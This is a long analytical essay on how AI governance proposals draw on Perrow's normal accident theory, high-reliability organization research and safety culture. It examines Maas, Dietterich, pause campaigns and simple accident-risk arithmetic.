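# How frontier AI governance proposals use normal accident, high-reliability and safety culture theory

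## The three theories and how this survey reads its texts

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. The industry is young, so people who write proposals and rules for it often turn to research on older hazardous technologies such as nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. Three bodies of that research recur. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies will eventually have accidents, however well people run them. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how some organizations ran dangerous technologies with very few accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear safety officials began to write about "safety culture", the weight that people in an organization give to safety.

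There is a case for not building some frontier AI systems at all if Perrow's argument holds for them, and for building them under the right management if the Berkeley findings apply instead. So it matters what the original researchers claimed and how much of it policy papers retain.

### Perrow and Three Mile Island

Perrow built normal accident theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened to let it out, as designed. The valve then stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed. For more than two hours, cooling water drained out through it.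 The operators were watching a gauge that showed plenty of water, because steam in the system was pushing up the level where the gauge measured it. They had learned in training to fear overfilling, so they cut back the emergency water supply.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they defeated the safeguards, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who had just arrived in the control room had not seen what was wrong. Perrow concluded in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in the online essay *High reliability organizations*.

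This explanation relies on two properties of the system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not plan and cannot readily see. According to Perrow, its sources include components packed close together, feedback loops, parts that serve several subsystems, and instruments that measure a condition only indirectly, as the water gauge did. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more interactively complex than an assembly line. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so quickly and rigidly that there is little slack in which to stop a failure from spreading. People can pause the process, change its order or use a substitute only if the designers planned for it.

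The two need not go together, and Perrow set them against each other in a chart with four boxes. These are some of his placements:

| | Linear (simple) interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected normal accidents only in the top right box. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but another dean can stand in for an absent one and people can reverse a bad decision. A failure in a dam spreads at once and may be impossible to stop, but engineers can trace it to a component that gave way. Only a system with both properties can fail in a way that operators cannot understand and have no time to work out.

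Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system's structure, but he thought they were rare. He wrote that component failure accidents, which somebody could have prevented, are far more common. He counted Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill among the avoidable accidents, because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. Citing those disasters as illustrations of his theory therefore conflicts with his own classification.

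Perrow also distinguished accidents from catastrophes. The gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984 killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential for harm. None became a catastrophe on that scale, because other conditions were missing, such as the wind or a dense population nearby with no warning. Catastrophe is therefore not inevitable just because accidents are, and Perrow's theory supports only the claim about accidents.

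Perrow also thought that the two properties require contradictory kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, since events move fast and only the top of the organization can see the whole system, but complexity requires decentralized control because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency. For systems that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident, he recommended abandoning them, scaling them back sharply, or rebuilding them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. The theory is not purely fatalistic, since it allows for rebuilding. Perrow observed that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become less complex or less tightly coupled over time. Air traffic control, for instance, became less tightly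 coupled once controllers could hold aircraft to separation rules and narrow routes.

### The Berkeley fieldwork and the five principles

The Berkeley researchers, by contrast, studied organizations that seemed prone to fail but had not. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began the project in the mid-1980s, and Karl Weick of the University of Texas soon joined them. In her history of the project, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts names three organizations: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. An early article by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, lists the utility's management of its power grid as the third case instead, which is why later accounts sometimes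 mention a reactor and sometimes a grid.

The researchers used close observation. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because both require the researcher to already know roughly what is going on.

The carriers surprised Rochlin and colleagues. A carrier replaces nearly its whole crew every forty months or so, and many of the sailors on deck are about twenty years old. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop flying at once, without asking a superior, and nobody penalizes him if he is wrong. Training never stops, and they compared the ship to one gigantic school. They also followed a carrier whose preparation for deployment the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money, and reported that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

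Roberts describes a general pattern in which authority follows rank in routine work and moves to whoever has the expertise when the tempo rises. If that is right, it partly answers Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. Her summary of the early findings also includes heavy redundancy. Nuclear-powered carriers of the time used twenty different communication devices, and a second crew member watched what the first did.

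The founders of high-reliability theory were fairly modest about their work. Rochlin and colleagues open their article by granting that the idea of normal accidents appeared well grounded in experience and theory, and they warn that their exposure to aircraft carrier operations had been limited. Roberts concedes that the group studied subunits, such as flight operations, and not the whole ship or the Navy. She adds that researchers in the field still mostly choose their cases by outcome, starting from organizations they already believe to be reliable.

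The field has never agreed on a definition either. A high-reliability organization (HRO) is roughly one that runs a hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than people would expect. Roberts proposed that an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that it is hard to think of any organization that would not meet this test.

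The well-known list of five HRO principles is a later product and a different kind of work. Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published it in 1999, in a theoretical paper on what they called collective mindfulness. The Berkeley researchers had described the conditions under which reliable organizations operate. The 1999 paper, according to a summary in an online guide to research on psychological safety, The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, was about what people in such organizations do from moment to moment to keep small errors from adding up. The five are:

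1. Preoccupation with failure. People treat any lapse or near miss as evidence about the health of the whole system, and they distrust a long run of success.
2. Reluctance to simplify interpretations. They keep several explanations of an odd event alive and look for colleagues who see it differently.
3. Sensitivity to operations. They maintain a shared, current picture of what the system is doing.
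4. Commitment to resilience. They build the capacity to contain and recover from surprises that no plan foresaw.
5. Underspecification of structures. Decisions move to whoever has the relevant knowledge, wherever that person sits in the hierarchy.

The fifth item is now usually called "deference to expertise", as it is in Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected*, which they wrote for ordinary businesses. By then the list, which had begun as a description of unusual organizations, had become advice for any company that wanted fewer unpleasant surprises. Roberts finds it disconcerting that "HRO" has become a marketing label.

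The Berkeley fieldwork produced close descriptions of a few organizations that were already doing well. The five principles come from the 1999 paper, in which Weick and his co-authors proposed a mechanism that might explain that success. The two are easy to confuse. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, one of the earlier papers to bring this research into AI, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) writes that the Berkeley researchers summarized their findings in five attributes. He cites the 1999 paper, but none of the three founders was an author of it. The distinction matters because calling the principles "findings" suggests that researchers observed each of them making organizations safer.

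### Safety culture and the normalization of deviance

Safety culture has no founding theorist. The term came into general use through the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. The group used it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and defined it in a 1991 report as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, as an overriding priority, the attention they deserve. In plainer terms, it is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organization's members give to safety.

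The definition works well as a goal for managers and inspectors, but less well as an explanation. If inspectors recognize a strong safety culture by the attention people give to safety, they can't then cite the culture as the reason for that attention. Scholars still argue over whether culture in this sense causes anything or is a name for a mixture of rules, incentives and habits that they would do better to study separately.

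The sociologist Diane Vaughan contributed a related idea, the normalization of deviance, in her 1996 book on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. It is the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing has yet gone wrong. Each uneventful departure changes what they regard as ordinary, so the next one looks small, and nobody has to break a rule knowingly. At NASA, engineers and managers had judged damage to the booster rockets' seals acceptable on flight after flight. Barry Turner anticipated the idea in 1978, when he described how small failures can incubate unnoticed inside an organization.

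Both Perrow's camp and the Berkeley one can use Vaughan's concept, though it belongs to neither. Admirers of high-reliability organizations can use it to describe the decay that vigilance is meant to prevent, and pessimists can use it to explain why vigilance doesn't last.

### Sagan's statement of the dispute

The political scientist Scott Sagan set the ideas of Perrow and the Berkeley group against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and asked which theory explained them better. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*, Sagan wrote that high-reliability theorists believe that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". On this view, good organization can prevent serious accidents even with very dangerous technology. Normal accident theorists hold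 that it cannot do so reliably in complex and tightly coupled systems.

The disagreement is clearest over particular remedies. High-reliability theorists recommend redundancy, meaning backups and independent checks. Sagan came to argue that redundancy may do more harm than good, and some cases support this worry. Dulac and colleagues recount that the Fermi reactor in Michigan nearly melted down in 1966 after a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant.

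The theories also differ on learning. The high-reliability school relies on organizations to study their near misses. According to Perrow's account of the book, Sagan found that the nuclear forces often failed to learn and that the lessons people drew could be counterproductive, because the groups involved were protecting their own interests. Production pressure and "macho" values took priority over safety. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory wanting. Perrow was hardly neutral, but this is a fair account of Sagan's conclusion.

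Some of the disagreement between the two schools is shallower than it sounds. Perrow accepted that better management prevents accidents. He thought most accidents were preventable and said people should try harder to prevent them. The schools disagree about whether trying harder is enough to rely on for systems in the top right box of his chart. The time span also matters. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) repeats an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that inevitability "is immaterial for practical purposes", since the inevitable accident may lie beyond the system's working life. That is reasonable for a chemical plant with a planned closing date, but less comforting where a single accident could be very large.

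### Four questions and a chosen sample

This survey applies the same four questions to every text on AI governance. The first is which ideas it draws on: Perrow's theory, the Berkeley fieldwork, the five principles, safety culture, normalization of deviance, or some mixture. A concept that part of the argument depends on counts for more than a name in a footnote.

The survey next considers how firmly authors put a borrowed claim, which they can state as fact, attribute to its source, or offer as a hypothesis about AI. Williams and Yampolskiy write in their own voice that at a large enough scale "any system" will produce normal accidents. A few lines later, they attribute to Perrow's theory the narrower claim that tightly coupled and complexly interactive systems will. Perrow made only the narrower claim, whereas the broader one would also cover systems such as assembly lines and trade schools.

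Proposals also differ in what they use the claim to support. They may call on companies or governments to halt some line of AI development, slow it down, allow deployment only under stated conditions, or place developers under outside oversight. The same theory can support more than one of these recommendations, so the step from premise to recommendation needs checking each time.

The last question is which limits authors admit. They admit a limit on the evidence when they say that the safety theory itself is weakly tested or that specialists dispute it. They admit a limit on the transfer when they say that something true of reactors or aircraft carriers may not be true of AI. Authors can admit one without the other, and some admit neither.

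Dietterich's short paper shows how the questions work together. He bases his argument on the five principles and mentions Perrow mainly to set up the problem. He attributes the claim that accidents are inevitable to Perrow, but leaves out tight coupling and calls the accidents "catastrophic", which Perrow did not. He recommends that organizations use AI in high-risk settings only if they can maintain high reliability, and he acknowledges neither kind of limit.

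This survey covers three groups of texts: policy papers and essays, the safety frameworks that AI developers publish about their own models, and laws, codes and standards. It includes the papers and essays because they draw on at least one of the theories, and the other two groups because they set out what developers promise or must do, whether or not they use the theories.

This sample includes papers because they already have the feature being studied, which is much the same weakness that Roberts concedes in research on reliable organizations. Counts from it describe only these texts, so they can't show what share of AI governance writing relies on accident theory, or whether that share is rising. Public documents are also poor evidence of what happens inside a company. A proposal may also share an idea with one of the theories without having borrowed it. A rule requiring developers to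 report near misses might draw on the Berkeley group's work, or its drafters might have copied it from aviation law.

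## The argument from inevitable accidents to restraint

Someone who accepts Perrow's theory and thinks it covers AI can get quite quickly to the conclusion that people should leave some AI systems unbuilt, or build them more slowly. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have accidents that nobody can foresee or stop in time.
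2. Advanced AI systems, together with the companies and software around them, are both.
3. More safeguards will not fix this, because each one adds parts that can fail and interact.
4. An AI accident could do harm that nobody can undo.
5. So developers should not build some of these systems, or should build them only as fast as they can make them simpler and more loosely coupled.

This argument is a reconstruction from several writers. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued for the first three steps, and Perrow drew the conclusion for nuclear technology. The people who now campaign for a halt to frontier AI mostly argue for it on other grounds.

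The claim about safeguards is the least intuitive, since adding a backup seems sensible. Perrow (1999), in *Normal accidents*, takes the claim from E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who studied cases in which a single cause disables several components at once, including backups. Hagen found that redundant components, engineers' main defense against these failures, were also their main source, and that every proposed fix added more components.

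The argument needs only the premise that safeguards can't reduce the risk to zero. The stronger claim that safeguards don't help would be false. *Book Review*, Piccard's (2011) course notes on Perrow's book, reports that a hydrogen explosion at Three Mile Island reached half the pressure the containment building was designed to withstand, and the building held.

### Maas on "normal AI accidents"

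In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) makes the fullest case in this sample for putting AI in the same category as reactors, and gives four reasons. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task such as trading or targeting, and more about their deployment than their training.

The first is that AI systems are complex and opaque. Often people can only infer what an algorithm is doing from its overall behavior, and all software has bugs (he cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code). When something goes wrong, operators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data, a virus or an input that an attacker had crafted. Opacity also makes it hard to learn from near misses, because people may not know what one would look like.

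His second reason is that AI systems in financial markets, in cyberspace or on the battlefield act so fast that a human supervisor may have no time to step in. He thinks they are arguably more tightly coupled than nuclear reactors. He also repeats his point about safeguards, that monitoring software, automatic fail-safes and tripwires are extra parts that can fail quietly and can make operators too trusting. Patriot air-defense crews in the 2003 Gulf War were acting out of habit when they approved mistaken requests to fire, and the missiles shot down friendly aircraft.

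The other two reasons concern incentives. Developers and operators have goals besides safety. A team facing a release deadline may not report an odd result that looks minor, and a company may keep an incident to itself for fear of revealing how its system works. Competition makes the other problems worse, because rivals feed one another's systems deceptive data, react faster, and rush barely tested systems into use. At the extreme, he imagines a "flash war" in which opposing military systems escalate against each other, as trading algorithms have in stock market flash crashes.

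Of these reasons, only complexity and coupling could make accidents unavoidable, while conflicting goals and competition are reasons to expect more frequent accidents. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow lists production pressure among the causes of *preventable* accidents, and writes that the quintessential system accident happens without it, when nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Pressure matters in his theory because it adds to the small failures that can interact. This distinction helps a regulator, who can change incentives more easily than the nature of machine learning.

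Some evidence also counts against assuming that whole networks of software are tightly coupled. Many people feared that computers would fail together when the year 2000 arrived. Perrow credits widespread repairs with preventing a disaster, but he also notes that many small systems did fail and that the failures stayed isolated. He concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. Stock market flash crashes suggest tight coupling, so the degree of coupling probably varies by sector.

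Maas partly concedes this by allowing two exceptions. The first covers AI systems whose decisions do not quickly lead to irreversible physical results, so people have time to catch mistakes. An algorithm that advises courts on sentencing may be badly biased, but human institutions act on its output slowly, and a person in the loop can be a relatively effective fail-safe. The second covers fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved wants safe operation, so rivals may share lessons. Maas says neither exception holds in directly competitive settings, above all military ones.

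His recommendations follow from the four reasons. He advises regulators:

- not to rely only on keeping a human in the loop, which at best sets up an operator to take the blame;
- to reduce coupling or opacity wherever possible, and to limit a system's autonomy or speed outside the environment its designers intended;
- to push organizations toward safety as a goal, including by sharing incident reports;
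- to encourage variety in AI architectures, so that one flaw does not bring down many systems at once;
- to fund research on explainable AI and on AI safety more broadly.

He thinks the precautionary principle in international law could justify many of these steps. He says there are no clear-cut answers to how to prevent normal accidents, and calls his list "largely speculative". One reason he gives for hope is that AI is more flexible than a nuclear plant, so designers have more room to rearrange it.

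He argues that because accidents are inevitable, deployment should be made safer, and he never calls for a ban. This is coherent because someone who expects accidents can still try to make them rarer and smaller. Anyone who cites him in support of a halt therefore has to supply their own argument that inevitable accidents justify one.

He borrows Perrow's whole theory, including both properties, and adds Sagan's work on nuclear near misses. His claims vary a good deal in firmness. Early on, he says that regulators must treat normal accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability" and that AI systems meet "all of the relevant criteria". By the end, he says it "appears plausible" that many AI applications are even more prone to such accidents than reactors or aircraft. He argues for conditions on deployment. He accepts that the theory may not transfer to every case, since he makes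 exceptions and says people should assess each technology on its own characteristics, but he admits no limits in the evidence, even though he cites the book in which Sagan set Perrow's theory against its rival. He also lists the Challenger and Columbia shuttle losses among the accidents to which people have applied the theory, citing Perrow's 1984 book, although both happened after 1984 and Perrow counted Challenger as avoidable.

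Later papers draw similarly moderate conclusions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) attributes to Perrow the view that complexity makes accidents unavoidable, without mentioning coupling, and relies on Maas to apply it to AI. It recommends explainable AI, keeping AI out of some socially important functions, and restricting its autonomy and speed. It doesn't mention the dispute about the theory. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) states as fact, citing Perrow, that failure is a "normal" behavior of a system. It recommends redesigning systems or adding system-wide controls, but its discussion of Perrow doesn't propose limits on where AI is used or on its autonomy and speed.

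Andrew Critch and David Krueger are more careful in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They attribute the theory to Perrow, mention both properties, and report correctly that he blamed Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl on management. They suggest that someone might one day put similar theories in quantitative form for the delegation of tasks to powerful AI systems, which is a tacit admission that nobody has yet. They use all this to propose research. (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also call accidents inevitable, but in a case for better-run organizations.)

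### What Perrow would have abandoned

To decide which technologies society should give up, Perrow drew a second chart, separate from the one for complexity and coupling. One axis is catastrophic potential, from system accidents and ordinary component failures combined, and the other is the cost of alternatives. Piccard describes the result:

| Verdict | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
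| Restrict | Somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety |

Perrow put chemical plants in the same box as nuclear plants for complexity and coupling, so he thought some accidents in them inevitable, and he still wanted society to keep and improve them. For him, then, inevitability was never enough to condemn a technology. (He later took a somewhat harder line. In *Accidents, Normal* he includes chemical plants among the systems whose owners governments might make pay for accidents, shrink, move away from cities or, in some cases, shut down.)

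Perrow also considered who gets hurt. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* lists his four kinds of victim: operators, other staff and users such as passengers, bystanders, and fetuses and future generations. He did not weigh harm to operators, and he counted more than a hundred deaths among passengers as a catastrophe. He ranked nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and accidents with engineered DNA worst because they could harm so many people in the last two groups, who mostly don't know about the risk and get little in return for it.

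Perrow called this weighing "impressionistic". The *Columbia* reviewer found his economics vague and considered his scant attention to ordinary pollution a serious weakness. That gap affects his best-known verdict, on nuclear power. He thought it had cheap alternatives, including "safe coal-fired plants", but his definition of an accident excluded the everyday harm from burning coal. Someone weighing the risk of an AI disaster against what would be lost by going without AI could make a similar omission by leaving out any lives the technology would have saved.

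Perrow also answered the objection that rivals will go ahead anyway. In the 1980s, American investors argued that strict safety rules would lose them the race with Japan in genetic engineering. Perrow replied that the public would get the same benefits whichever country's firms it bought from. This is a reasonable point about benefits, but it doesn't address harm that can cross borders, which is the worry for a country considering pausing AI alone.

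Perrow's view if anything hardened over time. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* after the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) accepted that regulation, design, training and mindfulness can always do more to prevent serious accidents, but argued that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are "just too dangerous to exist".

### What advocates of a halt cite

Campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, do not use that sentence in their main public statements, although it would suit their campaign. They do not use the theory behind it there either.

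*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The letter and its footnotes don't mention Perrow, normal accidents or any industrial disaster. The precedents it cites are technologies that society has held back: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research on viruses, and eugenics. Its closest phrase to Perrow's vocabulary is "unpredictable black-box models". But some signatories knew normal accident theory, including Critch and Roman Yampolskiy, who had each already co-written papers that used it.

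The proposed pause was also narrower than commonly believed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that the letter did not imply a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, as quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its context paragraph lists dangers from economic obsolescence to extinction, but it doesn't mention accident theory or describe an accident. It also says that AI tools short of superintelligence may bring great health and prosperity. This is a claim about the cost of alternatives,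 and it would put superintelligence in the corner of Perrow's chart for technologies he wanted to abandon, though the resemblance looks coincidental.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use accident stories in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) quotes them as writing that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimized and ignored, "from leaded petrol to Chornobyl". These two examples support the claim that people in charge dismiss warnings, but neither illustrates a normal accident. Leaded petrol did its damage when people used it as intended, and Perrow thought Chernobyl avoidable. The reviewer replies that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, such as Y2K. Y2K is a poor example if Perrow was right that repairs prevented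 the catastrophe.

The book's central argument doesn't depend on normal accidents. According to *AI Ethics*, a summary from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, the thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone dies, because nobody knows how to make such a system's actions match human interests. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky had already written in 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that humanity was not going to solve this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster as the normal result of the first success in building superintelligence, whereas Perrow described rare and unlucky combinations of small faults in systems that mostly work.

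The campaign group PauseAI takes a similar line on current methods, but its *Mitigating pause failures* proposes banning only the largest general models, and resuming once it becomes possible to build AI that is provably safe. PauseAI warns that putting all development in one organization would create "a single point of failure", a general engineering phrase with no special link to Perrow. Commenters on *AI Pause*, a post that argues for pausing as soon as possible, draw a comparison with Covid and debate whether a pause could serve as a trial run. One announces a march of about 110 people on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to ask their leaders to commit to pausing if others do.

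These campaigners borrow accident stories at most, so there is no statement of the theory to assess for firmness or admitted limits. The theory may be absent because it conflicts with the conditions they set. The 2023 letter asks for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", the 2025 statement for a scientific consensus, and PauseAI for proof. All three assume that enough work could make the technology safe. Perrow's theory starts from the claim that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect. On his view, a pause that ends only with provable safety would last forever, unless someone first found a way to make the systems much simpler.

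### From "inevitable" to "stop"

Whether adopting the theory would help the campaigners depends on numbers that the theory does not contain. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of a serious accident every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *T* years without an accident is (1−*p*)^*T*, so the chance of at least one is 1−(1−*p*)^*T*.

| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 1,000 years |
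|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

In every row the figure approaches 100% if the system runs long enough, so an accident is always "inevitable". But hardly anyone would treat a 40% chance over a working lifetime like a 0.5% chance. Perrow knew this, and wrote that the word "normal" was "not a statement of frequency", adding that it is normal for people to die even though each person dies only once.

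An accident is inevitable in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too fast. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having an accident is only about 2%. Perrow saw systems elsewhere become simpler and more loosely coupled, but AI may not follow that path, since developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. Total risk also depends on the number of systems. A hundred independent systems, each with a 0.01% yearly risk, together carry about the same risk as one system at 1%.

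Engineers have tried to estimate *p* for nuclear reactors, with mixed results. A US government study in the 1970s predicted one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation, according to *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an online post about it. The Three Mile Island accident came after about 500 reactor-years. If the prediction had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been about 2.5%. The early accident could have been bad luck, but the study also hadn't covered that type of reactor. Estimating *p* from past accidents isn't much easier. Piccard notes that fewer than 35 of those 500 reactor-years came from plants as large as Three Mile Island, so the rate is one accident in about 500 reactor-years or one in fewer than 35, depending on which reactors count as similar. In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of something worse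 than Three Mile Island by 2005 at 50% or more, or at least 3.4% a year, as the *Columbia* reviewer reports. No American reactor had such an accident, but if the chance was close to 50%, that is only weak evidence against the estimate.

There is no record of accidents to count for AI systems that could do irreversible harm on a global scale, and such a record would come too late to prevent that harm.

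A high *p* would not settle whether to stop, either. In the DuPont company's nineteenth-century gunpowder mills on the Brandywine River in Delaware, explosions were frequent. The company expected them, so it built three strong walls around each mill and a flimsy one facing the river, which sent the blast out over the water. Piccard points out that this is hard to do with today's large chemical plants near cities, and it would be harder still with software that can copy itself across a network. But the example shows that whether inevitable accidents are a reason to stop depends on how large the harm would be and how far it would spread.

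Irreversibility is therefore the most important premise. If an accident could kill all eight billion people alive, a 0.5% chance of it amounts to 40 million expected deaths. A country can learn from the loss of a power plant, but no one would be left to learn from extinction. Restraint can therefore be right even when *p* is very low. The signatories of the 2023 letter came close to this view when they wrote that confidence in a system's safety should increase with the size of its possible effects.

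This is a good argument, but it no longer depends on accidents being inevitable. It would be just as strong for a single 0.5% gamble in a system that was neither complex nor tightly coupled. It also needs the probability of a catastrophe, not just of an accident. If only one accident in twenty became a catastrophe, a system with a 1% yearly chance of an accident would have about a 2.5% chance of a catastrophe over 50 years, not 40%. Low-probability disasters also allow for responses other than restraint. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues for regulations that prepare society for rare, extreme harms from AI.

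Developers who slow down also have to use the time to reduce the risk. Suppose they stop for five years and cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. The risk over the following 50 years then falls from 40% to 5%. If they learn nothing during the pause, the 50-year risk is still 40% and starts five years later.

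## The argument that well-run organizations can operate AI safely

Writers who draw on the high-reliability research argue that developers could reduce the risk by improving the organization around the AI. The Berkeley researchers saw that some organizations run very dangerous technology with few disasters, and that much of what people there do is ordinary, such as reporting mistakes and training constantly. These writers argue that companies that build or use AI could adopt the same habits and run dangerous systems with few disasters too.

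The argument could fail in three ways. The organizations' good safety records might come more from money, regulation or luck than from their habits. The habits might matter but be hard to copy. Or they might work on a flight deck but do little for a company that trains AI models. Advocates tend to discuss the last possibility more than the other two.

### Dietterich's three lessons

Dietterich put the case briefly in 2018. He starts from the point that a human organization deploys every AI system, so what has to be reliable is the people and the software together. He draws three lessons from the research, and one is about design. He wants engineers to build the five high-reliability principles into AI systems, roughly as follows:

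| Principle | What the AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Watch its own behavior, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses |
| Reluctance to simplify | Combine several different models, so that an error in one does less damage |
| Sensitivity to operations | Share a picture of the situation with its users, who must be able to understand and predict it |
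| Commitment to resilience | Plan with people as events unfold, instead of following a fixed policy |
| Deference to expertise | Keep track of what it knows and what each person knows, and send problems to the right human |

Dietterich presents these as directions for research. The principles describe how groups of people behave, and he cites no evidence that software with matching features makes an organization safer. He also credits the principles to the Berkeley fieldworkers, which makes the advice look better tested than it is.

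Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition. The South Wales police reported that 15 deployments at public events found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and produced 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich calls this a false alarm rate of 91.3%, which is the share of alarms that were wrong (2,451 out of 2,685), not the share of passers-by whom the software mistook for someone else. Police who want to miss nobody have to accept weak matches, and because few people in a crowd are wanted, most of the alarms will be wrong.

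Dietterich thinks a police force could manage this. Officers could check every alarm, look for patterns in the errors and keep the list of warrants accurate. He admits that he doesn't know what the South Wales police did. He also considers a proposal to put face recognition into the body cameras of American police. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no chance to check an alarm carefully, and he finds it hard to imagine any organization that could fix that.

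The software could make the same mistakes in both settings, but people have time to check an alarm at a public event and not in a gunfight. In Perrow's terms, the gunfight is tightly coupled. Dietterich's summary leaves out coupling, which is half of Perrow's theory, and complexity alone doesn't explain why one use of face recognition should be manageable and the other not. With coupling included, Perrow's theory distinguishes the two cases for the same reason Dietterich does.

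The argument for good organization therefore becomes an argument for restraint wherever good organization cannot be achieved. Taken literally, Dietterich's rule would exclude many users, but he offers no test for who qualifies. In both of his police examples, he judges by what he finds easy or difficult to imagine. Researchers usually recognize a high-reliability organization by its long record, and a new use of AI has no record. Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid the operation that could create such a record, unless regulators allowed trials where little could go wrong.

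His remaining lesson is that AI should monitor people. He hopes that software will one day detect overconfidence, complacency and hubris in a team, and he wants it to have the power to halt operations when it does, as the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck already can. But dangerous complacency is presumably uncommon and hard to recognize, so the South Wales figures suggest that a detector set to catch all of it would mostly raise false alarms. People would then learn to ignore it.

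Halting an AI system isn't always safe, either. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger note that one doctor can safely take a sick day, but all the doctors in a hospital can't take the same day off. Shutting down only part of a system may be even worse. They compare this to pilots taking off while the air traffic controllers are on strike.

Dietterich's one example of an organization that deliberately adopted high-reliability practices comes from Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which carried an automated ship-defense system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The Navy then introduced high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers. Scharre suggests that any military using autonomous weapons would need to be a high-reliability organization.

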